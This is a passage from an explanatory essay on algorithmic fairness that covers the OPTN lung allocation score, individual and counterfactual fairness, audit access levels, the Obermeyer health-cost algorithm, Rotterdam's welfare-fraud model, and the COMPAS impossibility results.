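An organization can go beyond restricting the inputs and publish the entire formula. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for distributing donated organs in the United States, has done this for lungs. Its *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score* explains the calculation and the system it replaced in 2023. The old system sorted patients into groups, such as those with the donor's blood type within 250 nautical miles of the donor's hospital, and ranked them by medical score only within each group. A patient 251 miles away could therefore come after everyone at 249 miles, however ill she was.

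Under the new system, every patient gets a total score for each available organ, and the patient with the highest score has priority. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* bases 25% of the score on how likely the patient is to survive a year on the waiting list. Another 15% is for "candidate biology", which gives extra points to people whose blood type, immune system or height makes a suitable donor hard to find. The rest of the score covers expected survival after the transplant, access for particular patients, and how efficiently the organ can reach the recipient.

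The weights can decide who gets the organ. For example, one patient might have 60% of the available points for urgency and 20% of those for biology, while another has 40% and 80%, and they are equal in everything else. If urgency has a weight of 25 and biology 15, the first patient gets 15 + 3 = 18 points from these two parts and the second gets 10 + 12 = 22. If the weights were 35 and 5, the first would get 22 and the second 18.

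OPTN involved people other than doctors and programmers in this choice. In August 2020, members of the transplant community helped to set priorities through a method that turns people's pairwise comparisons of criteria into weights (OPTN, 2020). According to Valapour, several rounds of "revealed preference" analysis, which infers what people value from the choices they make, produced the weights of 15% for biology and 20% for patient access. The committee in charge then asked for more analysis of how different weights for urgency, survival and efficiency would affect patients. OPTN (2021) set out the full proposal in a briefing paper for the network's board.

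Early results look mostly good. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) reviews studies that found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, with no loss of short-term survival after surgery. Access also seems to have improved for women and for short patients. But in October 2025 the federal health agency that oversees the network reported that more lungs had gone to patients out of the official order since the new score took effect. The agency could count these departures only because the rules set an official order. The board responded with emergency changes, and OPTN has since published a revised score that lowers the weight for waiting-list survival to 23.61% and the weight for biology to 14.17%.

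### Treating similar people similarly

A points system fixes how much each factor counts. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a more general rule, now known as individual fairness, that leaves the formula open. Any two people who are similar for the purpose of a decision should get similar treatment. Let M(x) be the probabilities of the possible decisions about person x, such as a 90% chance of approval and a 10% chance of refusal. Let d(x, y) be the distance between two people, which is small if they are similar, and D the distance between their probabilities. Then for every pair of people:

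D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

For a loan, D can be the difference between two applicants' chances of approval. If one has a 90% chance and the other 60%, D is 0.3, and the rule allows that difference only if the distance between the applicants is at least 0.3.

An ordinary lender with a score cutoff of 0.70 breaks this rule. It approves an applicant with a score of 0.71 and refuses one with 0.69, so D is 1, the largest possible value, for two almost identical applicants. If the distance between applicants is five times the difference in their scores, these two are 0.1 apart, and their chances of approval may differ by at most 10 percentage points. The lender could comply with a lottery in which the chance of approval rises steadily from zero at a score of 0.60 to 100% at 0.80. Many applicants would probably find a lottery odd, but a sharp cutoff is also arbitrary for people close to it.

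Approving everyone or no one also satisfies the rule, because D is then always zero. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the lender choose the policy that costs it least among those that satisfy the rule, and they show that a standard optimization method can find it. This leaves the lender free to pursue its own business aims. Two companies can use the same measure of similarity even if one wants to advertise a product to people with poor credit and the other to people with good credit.

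The rule prevents some abuses that a comparison of group totals would not reveal. A lender could achieve statistical parity by approving the least creditworthy members of group B, then point to their defaults as proof that the group is a bad risk. Individual fairness forbids this, because the lender must treat the group's better applicants much like similar applicants in group A. It guarantees statistical parity only if the two groups as a whole are close to each other under the chosen measure. For groups that are far apart, Dwork and colleagues propose "fair affirmative action", which enforces parity and applies the strict similarity rule only within each group.

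This approach depends on the measure of similarity, and Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that justifying one is among the hardest parts of their proposal. They want the measure to be public and open to revision, and expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organization to propose it. Rough versions already exist, such as credit scores and the combinations of grades and test scores that colleges use. Software can help compare people within one group, but comparing people from different groups may take human judgment. For example, if members of group B had fewer chances to save than members of group A, someone has to decide whether a person in B with $2,000 is similar to a person in A with $2,000 or to one with $5,000.

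Procaccia and de Raaij mention asking randomly chosen people how similar two individuals seem and having a computer learn a measure of similarity from their answers. That measure could also pick up the respondents' prejudices. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) presents a method that needs only a small random sample of such comparisons, but its guarantee is weaker because it requires similar treatment for similar subgroups, not for every pair of individuals.

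### Written instructions for language models

An employer that uses a language model to sort job applications can write its rules in ordinary sentences. The companies that develop these models also write general rules for them. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI told its models not to treat people differently because of protected traits unless there is a legal or otherwise legitimate justification. It also asked them to apply the same standards to similar requests, which is a way to express individual fairness without a formula.

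Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Under the constitution, businesses that build products on Claude can customize its behavior, but they can't have it take part in illegal discrimination against their users. The constitution also includes fairness among the many values that Claude should weigh against one another.

Both documents use words such as "legitimate" and "illegal" that the model has to interpret in each case. They also differ from a rule that removes race from a list of inputs, because a language model that reads a job application still has the applicant's name, address and school, and telling it to disregard them does not guarantee that it will.

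### What a rule leaves to judgment

Someone has to decide which reasons are legitimate. US courts have done so in several areas, and Bartlett and colleagues list creditworthiness for loans, risk of loss for home insurance and ability to pay rent for tenants. The legitimate reasons can be narrow. In 1989 a federal court rejected New York's use of SAT scores to award scholarships because the scholarships were meant to reward achievement in high school. A lender might find it profitable to charge more to borrowers who don't compare offers, but Bartlett and colleagues maintain that not comparing offers has nothing to do with creditworthiness and can't justify racial differences in price.

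No list of irrelevant traits works for every decision. Height was a poor reason to reject a prison guard, but the lung score gives shorter patients points because they have more trouble finding lungs that fit. Judgments about which people are similar can also depend on the circumstances. Some college admissions offices add points to the SAT scores of disadvantaged students, so that they count as similar to more fortunate students with higher scores. Supporters think this corrects a faulty measurement, while opponents think it treats students with equal scores unequally.

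Rules also apply to cases that their writers did not foresee. Earnest automatically rejected non-citizens without a green card, even those who could easily have repaid. In its constitution, Anthropic gives this kind of problem as a reason for relying mostly on judgment. It grants that fixed rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but argues that following them rigidly can do harm when they no longer serve their purpose. OPTN keeps its formula but lets a review board approve exceptions for individual lung patients. The board can help a patient whose condition the score describes badly, but her place in line then depends partly on a decision that she could not have predicted from the published guide.

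## The case for inspecting the model

Suppose an audit shows that a lender approves 76% of group A and 62% of group B. The figures do not show whether the gap comes from real differences in income, a badly measured input or a label that misrepresents one group, and each cause needs a different remedy. The lender's written rules may not help much either. They specify which inputs the model may use, but training determines how it weighs and combines them. Supporters of model inspection therefore want to examine the model itself, along with the data and choices that produced it.

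Advocates of model inspection also doubt that good results prove fair treatment. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still reach its decisions in objectionably biased ways. A developer who knows the tests in advance can change the system's answers on them without fixing the underlying flaw.

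### Levels of access

How much an auditor can find out depends on what the developer lets them see. Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Choose inputs and see the outputs |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output |
| White-box | See every part of the trained model, including its weights, and retrain it |
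| Outside-the-box | Read documentation, code, training data and the developer's own test results |

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) say that black-box access is like crash-testing a car, and that access to the weights is like crash-testing it and examining every component. They argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. Developers can produce many different models from the same training data or procedure, so only the trained model gives direct evidence about the system in use. Black-box tests also expose fewer trade secrets, and an auditor can reuse them when the developer changes the model. But they cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and much of US law considers intent.

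Deeper access adds little when an audit only has to measure a gap. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small models with different gaps between two groups and had an auditing program estimate each gap. The program could make between 4 and 100 queries, and making more of them reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the program was fairly large. Access to the models' internals reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. Goyal and colleagues explain that a gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the outputs already contain the necessary information. Access mattered much more when the program had to detect whether a developer had replaced the model's real answer with a false one. The program did no better than chance when it saw only the final predictions. The models had just five inputs and used artificial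 data, so the figures may not apply to a real lender.

Seeing a model's scores, rather than only its decisions, helps an auditor modestly. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) found that scores can greatly reduce the number of queries an auditor needs for some fairness measures, but help little when a model is close to the permitted limit. Comparing average scores is also a slightly different test from comparing decisions, because two groups can have different averages and still have the same share of people above the threshold.

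None of this explains why a gap exists. To find out, inspectors can start with the material around the model and then examine its internals.

### Documents, data and code

An inspector can use documentation to decide where to look. If the people who rated the training examples came mostly from one group, the inspector can check whether the model reproduces that group's prejudices. A description of the training procedure also shows what the developers rewarded. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, whose formula for ranking posts around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's own data scientists found that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An outsider who had seen the formula earlier could have asked the company to justify it.

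An inspector who has the training data can count the people from each group and ask how each person came to be included. Code shows how the parts of a system fit together. A hiring system, for example, might sort applicants into job categories before it scores them, so an unfair result could come from the sorting rather than the score. Code can also show whether a developer ran the fairness checks it wrote.

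Inspection is often most useful for finding out what the model learned to predict, because accuracy tests will not reveal a faulty label.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known example comes from US health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that selects patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply algorithms of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The study used a large academic hospital's records on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The researchers knew the algorithm's inputs, scores and label, which outside researchers rarely do.

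The hospital's health system automatically identified patients for the program if their scores were in the top 3%. It also asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. At the 97th percentile, where automatic selection began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same score.

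The algorithm did not use race, and it was calibrated on its own label, the cost of a patient's care in the following year. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, that cost averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients, so a test of its cost predictions would have shown little wrong. But care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poorer patients' difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and bias among doctors. A model that predicted cost accurately would therefore underestimate how much care Black patients needed.

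To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then trained three models of their own in the same way, changing only the label:

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
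|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients and made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones.

Doctors' judgment corrected only a small part of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the program had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level of the score.

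The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined health and cost but kept the same inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

The study supports inspection, but it also depended on good outcome data. A researcher with the scores and medical records could have found the gap in health without knowing the label. The label explained the gap, and knowing it led to a repair that did not require a different algorithm or the use of race.

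### Dividing a gap among the inputs

When the label is sound, an inspector may want to know which inputs produce a gap. Feature attribution answers this by dividing a model's output among its inputs. It is easiest with a simple formula. Suppose a lender calculates

score = 50 + 4 × income + 2 × years at current address

with income in tens of thousands of dollars. Members of group A earn $50,000 on average and have lived at their address for 8 years. Members of group B earn $40,000 and have lived at theirs for 5 years. The average scores are therefore

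group A: 50 + 4 × 5 + 2 × 8 = 86

group B: 50 + 4 × 4 + 2 × 5 = 76

| Input | Difference between the groups | Points per unit | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 4 | 4 points |
| Years at current address | 3 | 2 | 6 points |
| Total | | | 10 points |

Most of the gap comes from length of residence. The lender might defend this input as a sign of stability, while a critic might answer that members of group B more often rent and have to move when their rent rises. The calculation shows where the gap comes from but not whether length of residence is a fair reason for it.

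Attribution can also reveal differences that cancel out. If group A had averaged 5 years at its address and group B 7, both groups would have an average score of 80, but group A would still gain 4 points from income and lose 4 from residence. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) proposes a definition of equal treatment that covers such cases. A second model predicts each person's group from the contributions of their inputs, and treatment counts as unequal if the predictions are better than chance. This standard is demanding, because any lender that gives weight to income would fail it if the groups' incomes differed.

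In most learned models, the effect of one input can depend on the others. A model might give extra points to people who have both a high income and a long residence, so it is unclear which input should get the credit. The usual solution is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a game's winnings among cooperating players. An inspector adds the inputs one at a time, notes how much each one changes the result, and averages each input's changes over every possible order.

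Suppose the gap between two groups is zero with neither input, 2 points with income alone, 4 with residence alone and 10 with both. Income adds 2 points if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 4. Residence adds 4 or 8, so its value is 6. The two values again add up to the whole gap. In general, the Shapley value of input k is

φ(k) = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and k) − v(S) ]

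where n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that does not include k, s is the number of inputs in S, and v is the result that the inspector gets with a given set. The sum runs over every such set. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before k.

The number of sets doubles with each additional input. For 315 inputs, the number has 95 digits, so software has to estimate the values or use shortcuts. SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* shows how to explain a gap between two groups by dividing each person's score among the inputs, then comparing the average contributions in each group. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) applies the Shapley value to the gap itself. Datta, Sen and Zick developed related measures of influence for reports that could accompany a decision, such as one explaining why a lender refused an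 applicant.

An input's contribution can suggest what would happen if a lender gave that input less weight. In *Shapley meets Rawls*, Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026) describe a model in which income raises acceptance rates for both sexes, but more for men. Reducing its influence would narrow the gap but lower both groups' acceptance rates. If marital status helped men and hurt women, reducing its influence would raise women's acceptance rate and lower men's. In the paper's tests with US census data on income, most of the five attribution methods indicated that age and working hours disadvantaged women, while marital status disadvantaged men.

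Attributions depend on assumptions about how the inputs are related. If low income forces people to move more often, part of the 6 points attributed to residence is due to income. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) notes that dividing a gap among inputs ignores such causal links, and describes a method that divides it among causal paths instead. Some auditors cannot vary the inputs, for instance because a person makes the final decision. *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (2022) proposes estimating each input's "potential" contribution from past decisions alone.

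### Changing a person's details

Another way to inspect a model is to change one detail about an applicant and see what happens to her score. Suppose a model gives a score of 76 to a woman who earns $40,000 and has lived at her address for five years. If the threshold is 80, she would qualify with $10,000 more income or two more years at the same address. An auditor can find this out with black-box access, and the applicant can see how close she came.

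An auditor can test for discrimination in the same way, by changing the woman's recorded sex and checking whether the score changes. The score won't change in this case, because the formula does not include sex. But if discrimination at work has lowered her income, her sex has still affected her score indirectly.

Counterfactual fairness takes this into account. A decision is counterfactually fair if the person would have received the same one had she belonged to a different group, with everything that would have followed from that. Kusner and Loftus describe the idea in a 2020 article in *Nature*, which Stoyanovich and Wood reproduce in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a university course reader. Let A be the protected characteristic, X the other facts about the person, and D(a) the decision that she would receive if A were a. For a person whose actual characteristic is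 a, and for every other value a′ and every possible decision d,

P(D(a) = d | X = x, A = a) = P(D(a′) = d | X = x, A = a)

To use the definition, someone has to know what else would have been different if the applicant had been a man. This requires a causal diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. If the diagram has an arrow from sex to income, and being a woman has cost this applicant $10,000 a year, her score as a man would have been 80. She would have received the loan, so the refusal was not counterfactually fair. Another diagram might have no such arrow, because the women who apply to this lender earn less than the men only because the lender advertises to lower-paid women. Her score as a man would then still have been 76, and the refusal would be counterfactually fair.

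The lender's data could look the same in both cases. Kusner and Loftus stress that researchers generally cannot tell from a dataset alone which diagram is right, and recommend also using experiments and expert knowledge. For example, a researcher could send doctors two patient profiles that are identical except that one has a name associated with a particular ethnic group. Such experiments can underestimate discrimination, because few parts of a person's life are as easy to change as a name. Researchers can also test how much their conclusion would change if an assumption in the diagram were wrong.

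### Rotterdam's welfare model

The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports applied several of these methods to a system that the city of Rotterdam used to select welfare recipients for fraud investigations. About 30,000 people in the city receive welfare. From 2017 to 2021, officials ranked them by a risk score and each year investigated roughly the 1,000 with the highest scores. Some had to provide documents, and investigators searched the homes of others. Even a small mistake could cost a recipient part of their benefits.

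Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the material through public records requests and negotiations. Rotterdam handed over the code, the list of inputs, its own evaluations and eventually the model file. It refused to release the training data because of privacy concerns, but accidentally included it in the source code of some charts. The journalists contacted dozens of cities, and no other gave them this much access.

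The model used 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighborhood, debts and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. About 20 concerned language. The model combined 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions about a person, so nobody could work out how it treated people just by reading it.

The journalists therefore ran two kinds of tests. They first compared the scores of actual groups, such as parents and people without children. They then copied the whole dataset and changed one characteristic for everyone, so that, for example, one copy contained only men and the other only women.

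The two tests could give very different results. Parents appeared in the high-risk group about 1.7 times as often as their share of the data would suggest. When the journalists made everyone a parent of one child and changed nothing else, the figure was only 1.09, so most of the difference came from other inputs that tend to go with parenthood. Other inputs partly hid the effect of sex. Women's average scores were 0.01 higher than men's, but changing only sex made a difference of almost 0.02. In an artificial dataset the journalists created as a check, men were slightly more likely than women to be flagged, even though being a woman still raised a person's score.

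Language had a larger effect. People were 2.22 times as likely to be flagged when the journalists set everyone's Dutch skills to poor as when they set them to strong. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has concluded that selecting people as high-risk because of language is indirect discrimination based on origin. The effects also accumulated. People were more than five times as likely to be flagged when everyone was given the profile of a migrant mother in financial difficulty as when everyone was given that of a single Dutch man with the opposite characteristics.

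The training data raised further doubts. Age had the most influence on the score, and young people scored higher, but the data contained only 52 people under 27. A representative sample of the same size would have had about 880. Some people were in the data because of anonymous tips or because the city had investigated a particular group, such as young men in one neighborhood. The label counted honest mistakes as well as deliberate fraud. When Rotterdam evaluated the model, it found it only 50% better than random selection.

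The code contained a script to check whether the model selected too many people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status. Rotterdam confirmed that it had not used the script. It suspended the model in 2021 after similar internal tests found bias that the city could not remove. It accepted the journalists' overall findings and agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background.

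Lighthouse Reports could not tell whether the model was wrong more often about some groups than others, because it never received the labels showing who had broken the rules. If young people did commit more fraud, a good model would give them higher scores. Changing one characteristic at a time can also create unlikely people, such as a 65-year-old with a small child, and how a model scores them may not matter in practice. The investigation provides strong evidence of what raised people's scores, but weaker evidence of how many people the city investigated unfairly.

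### Internal representations and readable models

Some models, including those that process images or text, have no short list of inputs to change. They turn an image or a sentence into many layers of numbers, which inspectors can study. One tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict a trait, such as an applicant's sex, from the numbers in one layer. A successful probe shows that the information is present, though the larger model may not use it. If a good probe fails, the larger model is less likely to be using that information. Casper and colleagues consider such methods promising but still imperfect.

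Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that developers should avoid the difficulty by using models that people can read. She argued for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). An explanation of a complicated model is in effect a second, simpler model. Its outputs must sometimes differ from the original's, because otherwise it could replace the original. Rudin also disputes the common belief that complicated models are always more accurate. She finds that a carefully built simple model often does as well when the inputs are meaningful facts in a table, such as age or number of debts.

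One of her example models predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years, about as accurately as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offenses, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can check the prediction by hand, and anyone can see that the model treats young men and young women differently. But nobody could tell from the three rules that arrests are an unreliable label for crime.

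### Which influences to object to, and how much to explain

In the health case, predicting cost made some sense because the program was partly meant to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues objected because it was also meant to help the sickest patients. In Rotterdam, financial trouble raised people's scores. Officials could see debt as a reason to check someone's claim, but it is also one of the main reasons people need welfare.

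Causal diagrams do not settle such disagreements either. Even if everyone agreed that sex affects income and income affects loan decisions, some would blame the lender for passing on the effects of unequal pay, and others would blame only the employers. The basic form of counterfactual fairness rules out both the direct and the indirect influence of sex. Anyone who wants to allow some indirect influences has to say which ones and why.

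People also need different amounts of explanation. An applicant may be satisfied with the two or three reasons that mattered most, especially if she can do something about them. A regulator who suspects a faulty label would need more. Cen and Alur suggest starting with black-box access and adding more only when the auditor's question requires it. Casper and colleagues favor broader access, and propose letting auditors work on the developer's servers or premises under confidentiality rules. Companies worry about trade secrets, and the people in the training data have a claim to privacy. The Rotterdam journalists could run their tests on real people's records only because the city had released those records by mistake.

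## Whether a single measure can stand for fairness

Anyone who sets a target for outcomes has to say which results should be equal, and the same decisions can be fair by one common measure and unfair by another. In the loan example, the model satisfies equalized odds but fails predictive parity. The dispute over COMPAS, the US reoffending score, led researchers to prove that no model can satisfy both except in special cases, so a better model usually does not remove the need to choose between them.

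### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, and its developer labels these scores low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) or high (8 to 10). ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* examined scores from Broward County, Florida, which mainly used them to decide whether to release people before trial. The journalists matched the scores with public criminal records and checked whether police arrested each person for a new offense within two years. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend, so their false positives are people who had such a score but no new arrest in that time.

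| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of medium and high scores that proved correct | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica emphasized the scores' errors. Of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, 805 (45%) had a medium or high score, compared with 349 (23%) of the 1,488 white defendants. Among people who reoffended, nearly half of the white defendants had a low score, compared with 28% of the Black defendants.

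*Response to ProPublica*, from the developer equivant (then called Northpointe), "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. Its defense rests on the last row of the table, which shows that a medium or high score was about equally likely to prove correct in both groups, so a judge could read it the same way whatever the defendant's race. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) confirmed from the same data that COMPAS was approximately calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at the cutoff ProPublica used.

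Chouldechova also showed why the unequal errors matter to defendants. Suppose courts gave 12 months in jail to everyone with a medium or high score and no jail to anyone else. Among people who did not reoffend, 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had such scores, so Black defendants in this group would spend an average of 2.6 months longer in jail. Differences in criminal history explain only part of the gap in scores. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of previous offenses and seriousness of the charge.

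Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reported an important mistake in ProPublica's data on reoffending within two years, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But both sides calculated their figures from the same counts, and correcting the counts would not remove the conflict as long as the base rates differ.

### The arithmetic behind the conflict

Take a group of N people with base rate p. Let TPR be the true positive rate, FPR the false positive rate, and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of positive predictions that are correct. Predictive parity requires PPV to be equal across groups. The numbers of correct and incorrect positive predictions are

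true positives = N × p × TPR

false positives = N × (1 − p) × FPR

If 90% of positive predictions are correct, there is one false positive for every nine true ones. In general, the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV) / PPV. Dividing the second line by the first gives the same ratio, so

[(1 − p) × FPR] / [p × TPR] = (1 − PPV) / PPV

and therefore

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

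In the loan example, 80% of group A would repay, so p / (1 − p) is 4. The lender approves 720 good borrowers and 40 bad ones in that group, so PPV is 94.7% and (1 − PPV) / PPV is 40/720, or 1/18. With a true positive rate of 90%, the formula gives a false positive rate of 4 × 1/18 × 0.9 = 0.20, which matches the 20% in the original table.

Now suppose the lender wants its approvals in group B to be as reliable as those in group A, while still approving 90% of the good borrowers. Only 60% of group B would repay, so p / (1 − p) is 1.5, and the false positive rate must be 1.5 × 1/18 × 0.9 = 7.5%. The lender can approve only 30 of the 400 people in group B who would default, compared with 40 of the 200 in group A. Group B's approval rate falls from 62% to 57%, and its impact ratio falls from 0.82 to 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule.

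The lender can't raise group B's false positive rate back to 20% and keep 94.7% of its approvals in that group correct. At a 20% rate it would approve 80 people who would default, so it would also have to approve 1,440 who would repay, and group B has only 600 of them.

The formula also shows how much of the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates would remain if the tool had treated the groups alike in other respects. Among white defendants, 59.1% of those given medium or high scores reoffended, and 52.3% of those who reoffended had been given such scores. If both figures had been the same for Black defendants, their false positive rate would still have been 38%, compared with 23.5% for white defendants.

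### The impossibility results

Chouldechova's result follows directly from the formula. If base rates differ between two groups, a tool that satisfies predictive parity cannot equalize both false positive rates and false negative rates across the groups, though it may be able to equalize one of them.

The formula allows an exception for a tool that makes no false positives. If the lender approved 90% of the good borrowers in each group and none of the bad ones, all its approvals would be correct, and both error rates would be equal despite the different base rates. (A tool whose positive predictions were all wrong would also be an exception, but nobody would want it.)

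Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered calibration within each group, together with two balance conditions:

- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

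A scoring method can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the inputs reveal everyone's outcome with certainty.

The loan example shows how the proof works. Calibration means that the scores in each group must add up to the number of people who would repay, which is 800 in group A and 600 in group B. Let y be the average score of people who would repay and x the average score of people who would default. The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so

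800y + 200x = 800

600y + 400x = 600

The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, so the lender must predict perfectly, giving a score of 1 to everyone who would repay and 0 to everyone who would default. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions. For instance, the lender could give everyone the same score.

Chouldechova's result does not apply to a lender that approves only borrowers who would repay, but this one does. The lender would deny 280 people in group A, of whom 80 would repay, and 460 in group B, of whom 60 would. If it gave everyone it denied the same low score, 29% of the people with that score would repay in group A and 13% in group B, so the score would not be calibrated.

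The theorem holds for any way of assigning scores, including a loan officer's judgment. Kleinberg and colleagues also point out that when base rates differ, calibrated scores cannot have the same average in both groups. In the loan example, the scores must average 0.8 in group A and 0.6 in group B.

### Replies to the results

People may be willing to accept small differences instead of requiring exact equality. Chouldechova found that letting PPV vary a little between groups permits a much wider range of error rates. For COMPAS, though, the difference in PPV would not be very small. If Black defendants had the same error rates as white defendants, the formula gives a PPV of 70% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. If PPV were instead 59% for both groups and the false positive rates were equal, COMPAS would have to give low scores to about 70% of the Black defendants who went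 on to reoffend.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a scoring method can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. How close is close enough is a matter of judgment. In the loan example, the error rates are equal and the default rate among approved borrowers is more than twice as high in group B, yet the PPVs differ by less than 8 percentage points, which may seem tolerable.

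Another reply is that a decision doesn't need to satisfy every measure, because its purpose can show which one matters. Chouldechova thinks statistical parity can suit hiring or college admissions but is hard to justify for predicting crime. The choice of measure also depends on what happens to people with high scores. If they go to jail, false positives do the most obvious harm to defendants. If they get help, people who needed it but had low scores lose out.

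*Philosophy*, a chapter of online teaching material partly adapted from work by Weerts and colleagues, connects each measure with assumptions about what people deserve. Equalized odds rests on the assumption that people with the same true outcome deserve the same treatment on average, whatever their group. Statistical parity can make sense if the recorded outcomes are wrong, or if they are accurate but reflect unjust circumstances. *Fairness and Machine Fairness* proposes a similar framework that links measures to ideas about equality.

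Enforcing a measure may not help even when the assumption behind it is correct. The chapter gives the example of a disease that is equally common in two groups but harder to detect in group B because patients in that group more often have no symptoms. Equal treatment rates seem fair because the disease is equally common, but doctors don't know which undiagnosed patients in group B have it. If they choose additional patients at random to make the rates equal, they will give some healthy people an invasive treatment.

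Knowing the context doesn't settle which measure to use for COMPAS either. A judge has good reason to want a score that means the same thing for every defendant, while a defendant who would not reoffend has good reason to care how often people like her get high scores. Procaccia and de Raaij observe that researchers have proposed dozens of definitions over the last decade without agreeing on one, and think this slows the adoption of fairer systems.

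Another reply concerns the base rates rather than the measures. Gans (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, divides the difference between two groups' average predictions into three parts: a real difference in base rates, errors in measuring the outcome, and errors in estimating it. Better data and models can reduce the last two, but not the first.

For COMPAS, nobody knows how much of the gap in recorded reoffending reflects real differences in behavior and how much reflects differences in arrest, because an arrest is not the same as an offense. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If 60% of each group reoffended, and police caught 85% of the Black reoffenders but only 65% of the white ones, the recorded base rates would be 51% and 39%, almost exactly those in Broward County, even though the true rates were equal.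 The 60%, 85% and 65% are invented, and the data can neither confirm them nor rule them out. If the true base rates do differ, no measure of fairness will remove the difference, and the choice of measure can only affect who bears the burden.

### Whether parity tracks welfare or justice

Some critics think the impossibility results matter less than they seem to, because the conflicting measures are not good definitions of fairness. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue that error rates can differ between groups even when a decision-maker treats everyone by the same standard.

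In an example from Procaccia and de Raaij, a bank treats applicants with the same chance of repaying identically, yet its false negative rates differ between two groups. The bank knows every applicant's exact chance of repaying and lends to anyone with at least a 75% chance. In the first group, these chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and in the second, from 50% to 100%. The bank turns down 56.3% of the people in the first group who would have repaid, but only 41.7% of those in the second. The rates differ because the two groups' chances are distributed differently.

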